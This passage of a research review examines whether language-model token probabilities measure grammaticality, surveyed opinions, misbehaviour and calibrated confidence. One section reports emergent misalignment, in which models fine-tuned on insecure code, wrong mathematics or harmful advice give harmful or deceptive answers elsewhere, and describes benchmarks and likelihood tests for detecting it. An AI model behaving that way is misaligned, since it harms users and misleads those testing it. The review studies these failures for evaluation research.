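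Hu, Wilcox and colleagues accept that no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. Their formulas show that a grammatical sentence with an unusual message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B ranked about 80% of minimal pairs correctly, but when the researchers pooled the sentences, the AUC for telling grammatical from ungrammatical ones never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. Comparisons within pairs are therefore good evidence that a model has learned a grammatical contrast, but a single log-likelihood is a poor measure of whether one sentence is grammatical. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that, even if every sentence is either grammatical or not, how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair can carry information that a yes or no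 would lose.

Studies of models' internal states suggest that models know more about grammar than their probabilities show. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of base models to tell ordinary English sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The classifier then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard tests better than log-likelihood did, and it worked in other languages too. For Gemma 2 9B in Swedish, its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for log-likelihood. Log-likelihood did better at judging plausibility, as would be expected if it mixes grammar with meaning and the classifier mainly detects grammar.

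Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested whether such classifiers merely detect probable strings. They trained some on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would give wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 base models. When comparing the two sentences in a pair, their classifier was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models but up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. Direct likelihood can therefore also understate what a model has learned. However, finding information inside a model with a classifier doesn't prove that the model uses it.

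### Likely, true or asserted

Likelihood is well suited to testing grammar and everyday plausibility, because people mostly write grammatical sentences about plausible events. Truth is harder to test this way. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Few texts mention that a door was closed by hand, for example, so a model that predicts text well should give such a sentence low probability. A popular misconception may also appear in more texts than its correction. A model can learn both that the misconception is common and that it is false, but comparing the likelihoods of the misconception and its correction mainly measures how common each is in text.

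Style has a similar effect, because chat training can make the one-word answer "Canberra." much less likely without changing the information users get. A minimal pair corrects for such changes only if they affect both strings equally, and Mistral's results for active and passive sentences suggest they may not.

A model can also rank one sentence above another without being likely to assert either. Suppose it gives "The actor won the award" a probability of one in a billion and "The actor won the battle" one in ten billion. The model ranks the award first, but these probabilities don't show whether it would call the battle implausible, or ever mention either event. A tester who wants to know whether a chat model will tell users something false still needs its written answers.

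### Large models and reports about themselves

Most of the evidence in favour of likelihood comes from small or old models, and stronger ones can do well when asked directly. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the exact instructions that people had received, with C for correct and N for not correct. The two oldest were near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. The test sentences were public by then, which may have helped the models.

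Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models of different sizes on about 1,000 minimal pairs. They compared direct probability with eight ways of asking, each followed by "My answer is". Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by direct probability, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. Current chat models are far stronger than any of these, so asking them about grammar probably works well.

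Both methods were accurate, but their agreement on individual pairs was surprisingly close to chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs and κ would be 0. At the same accuracy, a κ of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5% of pairs, so most of each method's errors would still be on pairs the other got right.

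Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers are reports about its own probabilities. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this, because competent models tend to prefer the same sentences. So the researchers compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a twin's. They didn't match better, and even within a single model the correlation never exceeded 0.25.

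A second experiment, on next-word prediction, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could lead the models to agree. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after fine-tuning for that task. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, and they controlled for how similar the models were. They acknowledge that larger or commercial models might do better.

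These results matter for tests such as *CxMP*, which asked GPT-5 to pick the more likely of two sentences. GPT-5's answers may be good judgments about English, but there is no evidence that they show which sentence the model itself gives the higher probability.

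## Can answer probabilities stand for a model's opinions and conduct?

Opinion survey questions, such as how much stricter gun laws would reduce crime, have no answer key, so a tester can't mark the model's top answer right or wrong. Researchers instead compare the probabilities of all the options with the shares of people who chose each one. Safety researchers use probabilities in a similar way when they test whether a model gives a harmful reply a higher probability than a harmless one. A knowledge test uses only the order of the probabilities, but an opinion survey also uses their sizes, so researchers can mistake the effects of training or prompting on those sizes for the model's opinions.

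### From letter probabilities to an opinion profile

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test that many later studies copied. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters, as in label scoring, but keep the whole distribution instead of only the top answer. They set aside the "Refused" option and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

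Most of the questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all", so the score has to reflect how far apart two answers are. The researchers use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counted in steps along the scale. With N options, the alignment between a model and a group is the average over all questions of

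1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". Three imaginary models would score as follows.

| Model's probabilities | W | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All on "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| All on "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The even split scores highest, although a model could produce it without taking any notice of the question.

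Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The base model ada had a similarity score of 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.798 with liberals. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it was closer to liberals than to very conservative people, but further than ada from both groups.

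Much of that distance arose because text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of the probability on one option for most questions, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. When the researchers sharpened the groups' distributions towards their most common answers, the model was close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%.

The tuned models chose "Refused" as little as 1% to 2% of the time, even though developers train such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. This low rate is weak evidence of how often the models would refuse in conversation. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 2 7B write its answers, it refused about half of a similar set of survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured would appear in dialogue, and they don't regard models as having opinions of their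 own.

### Option order and the even split

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 43 models and 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. They measured how much each model favoured the letter A when the options appeared in random order. For a question with k options,

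A-bias = P(model chooses A) − 1/k

A model with no bias toward answer A scores 0, and one that always picks A on a two-option question scores 0.5. Every model had a substantial bias toward A, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Chat training didn't reduce it. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex turned GPT-2's apparent surplus of men into a surplus of women.

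The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the different orders. The base models' answers became almost perfectly even, regardless of the question or the model's size. Chat models varied more from question to question, but they were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

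An even split after averaging may mean that the model can't use the format, rather than that it has divided opinions. A model that always picks A, whichever option is labeled A, also ends up with the same probability for every option. The census questions are also an odd test of opinion, since they cover topics that don't apply to a model, such as having health insurance or giving birth in the past 12 months.

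But the same problem affects the OpinionQA scores. On the question in the table above, a model with an even split scores 0.83 with the group shown, but 0.63 with a second group that splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The model therefore seems to represent the more divided group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the OpinionQA polls and two international surveys. The base models had appeared to represent low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents best, and these groups' answers were closest to an even split. The models had appeared to represent people over 65 and widowed people worst, and their answers were furthest from even.

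Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and found their results robust, but that check doesn't answer this objection, because the link between alignment and evenness appeared with and without shuffling. Shuffling also changed how the models ranked. The reported shift of tuned models towards liberal and wealthy people could therefore come from order and letter biases, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer this only as a possibility.

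Order effects don't always favour the first option, and they also appear in sampled answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small chat model, Phi-3-mini, in the role of various people. Reversing the answer scale moved the average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model favoured options near the end of the list. The researchers reversed the scale for half of the responses to offset this.

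The order of options affects people's answers too, which complicates the remedy of averaging a model's answers over many orders. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that if everyone in a human survey saw the options in one fixed order, this average measures something different. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested whether models react to a questionnaire's design as people do, by reversing options, adding "don't know", removing the middle of a scale and scrambling letters within words. According to Hou and Wang's review, the nine models didn't reliably do so.

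### What happens when the model needn't choose

Forcing a model to choose an option can produce an opinion it would not otherwise give. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies that gave the test to language models forced them to pick one of its options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced, and that their answers changed again when they could respond at length. The answers also depended on how the models were forced and how the statements were worded.

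*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format. It collected millions of responses across personas and prompts, which would have been impractical with long written answers, and it cites evidence that models lean the same way on a range of political tests. These are reasonable grounds for using the test to compare conditions, but they answer Röttger and colleagues less well, because results from tests that all force a choice can agree with one another and still differ from the written answers users read.

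### Eight ways to get a survey answer

Many researchers give models opinion surveys for another purpose, to predict how *people* would answer. They can then check each method of getting answers from a model against people's real answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods in 32 million simulated responses. They used ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four surveys: one on the 2016 US election, two on the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and one on social change in the US. Each prompt described a real respondent and told the model to act as a political scientist predicting that person's answer.

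The table shows how much each method improves on the F1 score of first-token probabilities. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a method finds the people who gave each answer, with equal weight for rare and common answers. The table also compares the methods by Fleiss's κ, which measures how consistently a method gives the same answer when the options have letters or full text and when their order is reversed. Like Cohen's κ, it corrects for chance agreement.

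| Method | How the researchers get the answer | F1 gain, US 2016 | F1 gain, Germany 2025 | κ, models of 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Read the options' probabilities at the first token | – | – | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | Do the same with all other tokens blocked | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Read the probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
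| Restricted choice | Have the model write a valid option in a fixed form | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Have it write its reasoning, then a valid option | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | Have it write a probability for every option | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Let it write freely, then sort the text into an option | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Let it write freely, then turn the text into probabilities | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

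Every method in which the model writes an answer beat the three that use token probabilities. The gap was much smaller on the survey of social attitudes, which is the most similar to OpinionQA. On that survey, restricted choice gained only 0.015, too little to distinguish from zero, and restricted reasoning gained 0.052.

Part of the gap comes from invalid responses, which the researchers counted as wrong. Reading probabilities produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. Restricted choice also depends on token probabilities, but it uses them at a point where an option naturally comes next. The model writes a short record with a field named "answer_option", and the software allows only the valid options in that field. The position alone can't explain the gain, because the prefix "My answer is" also creates such a point and helped far less. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the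 fixed forms resemble tasks used in instruction tuning.

Which method is more stable depends on the size of the model. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, κ was 0.49 for restricted choice and 0.23 for first-token probabilities. In models with 1 to 3 billion, it was 0.18 for restricted choice and 0.34 for first-token probabilities. Having a model write its answer doesn't help if the model can't follow the answer format or the question.

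High stability isn't always good either. An extremely conservative, strongly Republican Texan who reported voting for Clinton was one of the hardest cases to predict. No method could infer that vote from the description, and a method that always predicts the party line would be very stable but wrong about this voter. The researchers therefore also compared the predicted shares of each answer with the real ones in groups such as women or residents of one state. Verbalised distributions did best or nearly best on every survey. In the two German surveys, their total variation distance from the real shares was 0.22 and 0.30 lower than that of first-token probabilities.

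These results are good evidence about how to use a model to predict other people's answers. They don't show how best to measure the model's own leanings, because a model that predicts conservative answers accurately may still write liberal ones when a user asks for its view. Ahnert and colleagues exclude measuring a model's own leanings from the scope of their study.

### Written percentages and letter probabilities

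A model can even give its highest written percentage to one answer and its highest letter probability to another. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three chat models about the opinions of people in 66 countries and regions covered by the World Values Survey. In one prompt, they asked for a typical respondent's answer as a single letter and read the probability of each letter. In the other, they asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option.

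| Model | Same top answer | Alignment, letter probabilities | Alignment, written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.9% | 0.765 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% | 0.804 | 0.865 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 60.5% | 0.779 | 0.843 |

The top answers differed on 37% of questions on average. Written percentages matched human opinion better by the alignment score because the shape of their distribution was closer. On a measure that compares only top answers, the two methods were about level. Human opinion had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 is an even split. The written percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

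The concentration may reflect the task as much as the model's estimate of public opinion. If 40% of Mongolians choose one answer and fewer choose any other, that answer is always the best single guess for a typical Mongolian. A probability near 1 for that answer's letter may therefore reflect confidence that the answer is the most common, rather than an estimate that nearly everyone chose it. This can't explain why the two methods favour different answers, but the evenness of the written percentages might explain some of those cases, since a tiny error can reverse the order of two options at 27% and 26%.

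An even distribution also brings back the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described. When OLMo was not told to imitate any country, its written percentages matched Mongolian opinion better than opinion in 64 of the other countries and regions. Its training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolian opinion happened to be close to an even split.

Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behaviour, because greedy decoding outputs the most likely token. With greedy decoding, "behaviour" fits their experiment, where the prompt required one character and warned that the researchers would not accept a longer answer. The term doesn't fit ordinary use. A user who asks about immigration will probably get several paragraphs, which may favour one side, describe several or decline to choose. "B" is one of many tokens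 that could start such a response, and its probability may be close to zero. The 37% therefore shows how often two tightly formatted tasks disagree, and a tester can't learn from either task what the model would write without the required format.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds the two distributions with weights w and 1 − w:

balanced distribution = w × letter probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

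They choose w so that the mixture stays close to the written percentages but usually keeps the top answer of the letter probabilities. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the share of questions with the same top answer as the letter probabilities rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from human opinion also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%. Most of the gain in agreement comes from the training, which penalises a mixture whose top answer differs from the top letter. The mixture may be useful for simulating a survey that collects letters, but it is not a better estimate of what people think.

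### A plausible crowd and a plausible person

Simulated answers can match a population's percentages on every question but combine differently from real people's answers. Suppose half of all employees agree that they are full of energy at work, and the same half agree that they are enthusiastic about their job. If a simulation draws the two answers separately, each with a probability of 0.5, about half of its employees will agree with only one of the statements, whereas no real employee does. Hou and Wang note that separate draws for the same profile can reproduce the right share for every question while removing the correlation between answers.

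Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, looked for this problem in a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about their work. They gave profiles of 100 of these employees to 47 models that write answers and 14 decision models, which return only a probability for every point on a scale. Averaged over the employees, the decision models' probabilities were much closer to the real distribution of answers than the same models' rounded answers were. But 33 of the 47 writing models reproduced the pattern of correlations between questions better than any decision model did. A writing model answered all 68 questions in one text, so each answer could depend on the earlier ones. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

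The researchers then asked whether the probabilities predicted each person's own answers. They needed a measure that rewards honest probabilities, and the usual choice is the sum of squared errors. If v is the forecast and p the true probability of each answer, Hou and Wang give the expected error as

Σⱼ (vⱼ − pⱼ)² + 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and that term is smallest when v equals p. For a person who would agree with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.50, and a forecast of 1 has 0.80. An overconfident forecast can therefore have a larger expected error than an uninformed even split, even if it favours the more likely answer.

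On such a measure, every decision model predicted individuals worse than the overall answer frequencies of other employees did, partly because the age, job and sector in each profile are weak predictors of a person's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same profile information, and it improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so no way of reading the model's output could have done much better. Hou and Wang report that richer descriptions helped in a study of 1,052 Americans, where adding interviews and survey answers raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%. People who took the survey twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

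### Comparing a good reply with a bad one

Safety researchers want to know what a model would do in situations that are often too rare or too dangerous to wait for. One approach is to supply a good and a bad reply and compare the probabilities the model gives them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released an influential early collection of such questions, called "model-written evaluations" because language models wrote the test items. Many items gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it, with one of two short answers marked as a sign of the behaviour being tested. Testers could then compare two token probabilities for each of thousands of items with little compute. Santurkar and colleagues cite this work as some evidence that the liberal leanings of tuned models also appear outside opinion polls.

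In 2026 researchers used similar comparisons to study emergent misalignment, a model's tendency to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the first demonstration, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) released EMERGE, a benchmark for this effect that supports four kinds of test.

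| Test | What the tester measures | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | A judge's scores for replies the model writes | Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample |
| A/B choice | Probabilities of the letters beside a good and a bad reply | Whether the model would write either reply |
| Sequence | Mean log-probability per token of each full reply | All other good and bad replies |
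| Pivotal token | Probabilities of a good and a bad next token after a partial reply | How often the model writes that partial reply |

An A/B choice also requires the model to link letters to replies, and the order of the options can affect its choice. EMERGE therefore randomises the letters and the order separately. A pivotal-token test avoids letters and can measure the model's probabilities at the point where a reply turns harmful. But if the harmful token has a probability of 0.5 after an opening that the model writes once in a million responses, the model produces that opening followed by that token only once in two million responses.

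Domingues and colleagues used only the free-form test in their experiments, so their results don't show how well the four tests agree. They still used probabilities to score the replies. Each judge model rated a reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged all the valid numbers, weighted by the judge's next-token probabilities. They left a response out of the main analysis if the number tokens and the refusal token together had less than 0.25 of the probability. Many studies that score the tested model's own answer letters lack such a check on option mass. The check also ruled out several newer OpenAI models as judges, because their interface returns at most five token probabilities.

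### Does relative preference predict written misbehaviour?

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a likelihood test and a free-form test on the same models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each prompt they had one aligned and one misaligned reply, and they computed the margin

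S = mean log-probability per token of the misaligned reply − mean log-probability per token of the aligned reply

A positive margin means the misaligned reply is more likely per token. ΔS is the change in the margin from the model before fine-tuning. For the written test, a judge marked a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

| Fine-tuning data | Mean ΔS, ten validation prompts | Mean S, nine test prompts | Misaligned written replies, same nine prompts |
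|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.290 | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Finance | 0.296 | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | 0.290 | −0.022 | 41.7% |

On the nine test prompts, the models' average margin between the two replies was close to zero, yet they wrote misaligned replies 39% to 51% of the time. A tester who expected misbehaviour only where the margin was clearly positive would have missed most of it. Changes in the margin were more informative. All three models shifted towards the misaligned reply on nine of the ten validation prompts. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least nine of ten would go towards the misaligned reply about 1% of the time.

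A second experiment also suggests that changes in the margin are informative. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads, which are small components of the network, with those of the original model. Replacing three heads lowered the margin by 0.057 in the medical model, 0.100 in the sports model and 0.120 in the finance model. Replacing five heads lowered the rate of misaligned writing by 16, 31 and 38 percentage points, respectively. The models rank the same way on both measures, but with only three models and different sets of heads, this could easily be luck.

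The choice of replies is another weakness. The medical model wrote both replies in every pair, and the researchers selected the pairs for a clear contrast. A test built from one misaligned model's output may detect that model's style better than it detects misbehaviour worded differently.

Comparing the probabilities of two replies can't show how often a model will misbehave, because the probability of misbehaviour is a sum over every misaligned reply and the test includes only one of them. Suppose a model refuses a request in 99.9% of its responses, while a particular harmful reply has a probability of 10⁻²⁸ and a particular harmless one has 10⁻³⁰. The harmful reply is 100 times as likely as the harmless one, but the model almost never writes either. A model can also misbehave often even though the harmless reply in the test is the more likely of the two, if a large share of its probability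 is spread over thousands of harmful replies that the tester didn't think of.

Testing more pairs makes the result more precise but doesn't remove this limit. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines what such tests estimate as the probability that a model scores the preferred reply in a random pair above the rejected one. At 95% confidence, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate this probability within 5 percentage points, and 4,612 are enough to estimate it within 2. The estimate applies only to the kind of pairs in the test. Li also warns that average score margins are less reliable than counts of correctly ranked pairs, because a few very long replies or rare tokens can dominate the average.

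### The case for likelihood tests

The best argument for likelihood tests is their sensitivity. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fine-tuning has doubled its rate, the tester would need roughly 235,000 samples from each model, using a standard statistical test. A likelihood test measures the probability of a given reply in one pass, however small that probability is, and if it doubles, the log-likelihood rises by 0.69. Developers could run such a test on every saved copy of a model during training and see a trend long before the behaviour appeared in a sample.

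Sequence scores can register very small changes in behaviour because every token affects them. On the 50 prompts that Haseeb and Tahir used to look for attention heads, ΔS averaged about 0.45. Over two replies of 100 tokens each, a ΔS of that size multiplies the ratio of the replies' probabilities by about 3 × 10¹⁹. The same sensitivity makes false alarms likely. Fine-tuning on harmless medical advice would also change the probabilities of medical phrases, and if one harmful reply becomes twice as likely, probability may only have moved to it from other harmful wordings. A useful test needs a comparison model with the same kind of harmless training and several wordings of each reply.

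Answer probabilities help with rare behaviour mostly because sampling needs many replies to catch it. Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned models wrote misaligned replies to more than a quarter of prompts outside their training subjects, which is often enough for ordinary sampling to detect easily. Sampling can also miss changes when the questions are too narrow. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. Written replies to their own 3,202 test items, which covered more topics, showed more discrimination in the models trained on insecure code and more deception in those trained on wrong mathematics.

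A tester can also combine the two kinds of test by scoring many pairs before and after fine-tuning, finding the prompts where the margin moved most towards the bad reply, and collecting most of the written samples on those prompts. The tester then uses the likelihoods only to choose prompts, and uses the samples to judge whether the model misbehaves. Because the tester chose those prompts for their large shifts, the model will probably misbehave on them more often than in ordinary use. Estimating the rate in ordinary use requires a separate sample of ordinary prompts.

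## Do probabilities still measure confidence after training?

Testers can also use a model's probabilities to decide how far to trust its answers. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but chat training tends to make them overconfident. Testers have tried to measure confidence better by rescaling the probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and comparing several written answers to the same question.

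### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 20 answers:

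| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The guesser gets 0.25, while a model that is always certain and always right gets 0. Researchers also define the ECE in slightly different ways. Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their figures aren't comparable with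 those from other studies.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose a base model answers two-option questions and gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.7 each time, but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest it can reach unless the model learns to tell which of its answers are wrong.

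Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that next-token training would probably make such an easy improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about strings that a model rates as likely. If their total probability differs from how often such strings occur, just scaling their probabilities up or down could reduce the model's loss.

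A reward for right answers doesn't have this effect. Suppose a question has two options, and the model's preferred letter is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that gives its preferred letter with probability q earns an average of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, although the model is still right only 60% of the time. The penalty in the RLHF objective limits this shift toward 1 but doesn't prevent it. With β = 0.1, a calibrated probability of 0.6 would become 0.92 under the formula for the ideal solution.

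*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing scores at least as well as expressing uncertainty.

### Calibration before and after chat training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and worked examples improved their calibration. The prompt had to list the options first, because otherwise the model would divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

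The researchers also asked the models whether their own answers were true and measured the probability they gave to "True". With 20 worked examples, this probability was reasonably well calibrated. Without examples, it was usually close to 50% and a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Models also judged short answers better when they were shown several of their other attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probabilities of the letters A to D against accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's points lie close to the line of perfect calibration, but post-training moved them well away from it. The report also credits post-training with large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful while its probabilities become a worse measure of confidence.

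The effect persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and chat versions of six models on MMLU, testing the chat versions with and without the chat template. They read the letter probabilities after "Answer:", so polite openings probably don't explain the results. The table shows the ECE.

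| Model | Base | Chat, no template | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the increase came from the training and only a little from the template. All six chat versions were more accurate than their base models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, improved from 49% to 58%. But the chat version's ECE was 0.42, the same as that of a model that is certain of every answer and right 58% of the time, so its probabilities gave almost no sign of its mistakes.

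### What rescaling can repair

A tester can make a model's probabilities less extreme by applying a temperature T to them:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 2.5, for example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. If training has only sharpened the distribution by multiplying the differences between log-probabilities by a constant, the right temperature reverses the change exactly. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely restored the calibration of an RLHF model on three tests. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can repair.

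Rescaling never changes which option ranks first, so it can't correct a wrong answer. It also can't add information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on every two-option question and is right 70% of the time. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers all these probabilities to 0.70 and the ECE to zero, but the right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. A single temperature also can't fix a model that is overconfident about history and underconfident about chemistry. The tester needs questions with known answers to choose the temperature.

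### Asking the model for a percentage

Tian and colleagues asked chat models how confident they were. Most of these models didn't return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that gave the most common one. They then asked each model to write its best guess and the probability that it was right. In another version, the model wrote four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess it rated most probable. The table shows the calibration error for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

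| Questions | Share of samples | Share, rescaled | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.140 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.451 | 0.317 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

Writing several guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets. Rescaling the sample shares helped less, perhaps because no temperature can lower a share of 1, which the model gets when all ten samples agree. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, while the gains for Llama 2 70B were less consistent.

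Better-calibrated confidence wasn't always more useful. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's written confidence had a lower calibration error than its sample shares (0.049 compared with 0.074), but it was worse at picking out the answers most likely to be right. The area under the curve that plots accuracy as the tester accepts less confident answers was 0.839 for written confidence and 0.915 for sample shares.

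Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got much worse results from written percentages, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71 in the six chat models. However, they asked about all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones, so a model that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. Tian and colleagues scored only each model's best guess, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results do show that chat models often give high percentages to wrong answers when asked about them.

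The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points for written percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked, although only one option could be right. Moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy way to reduce this overconfidence, but the totals were still between 135% and 243%.

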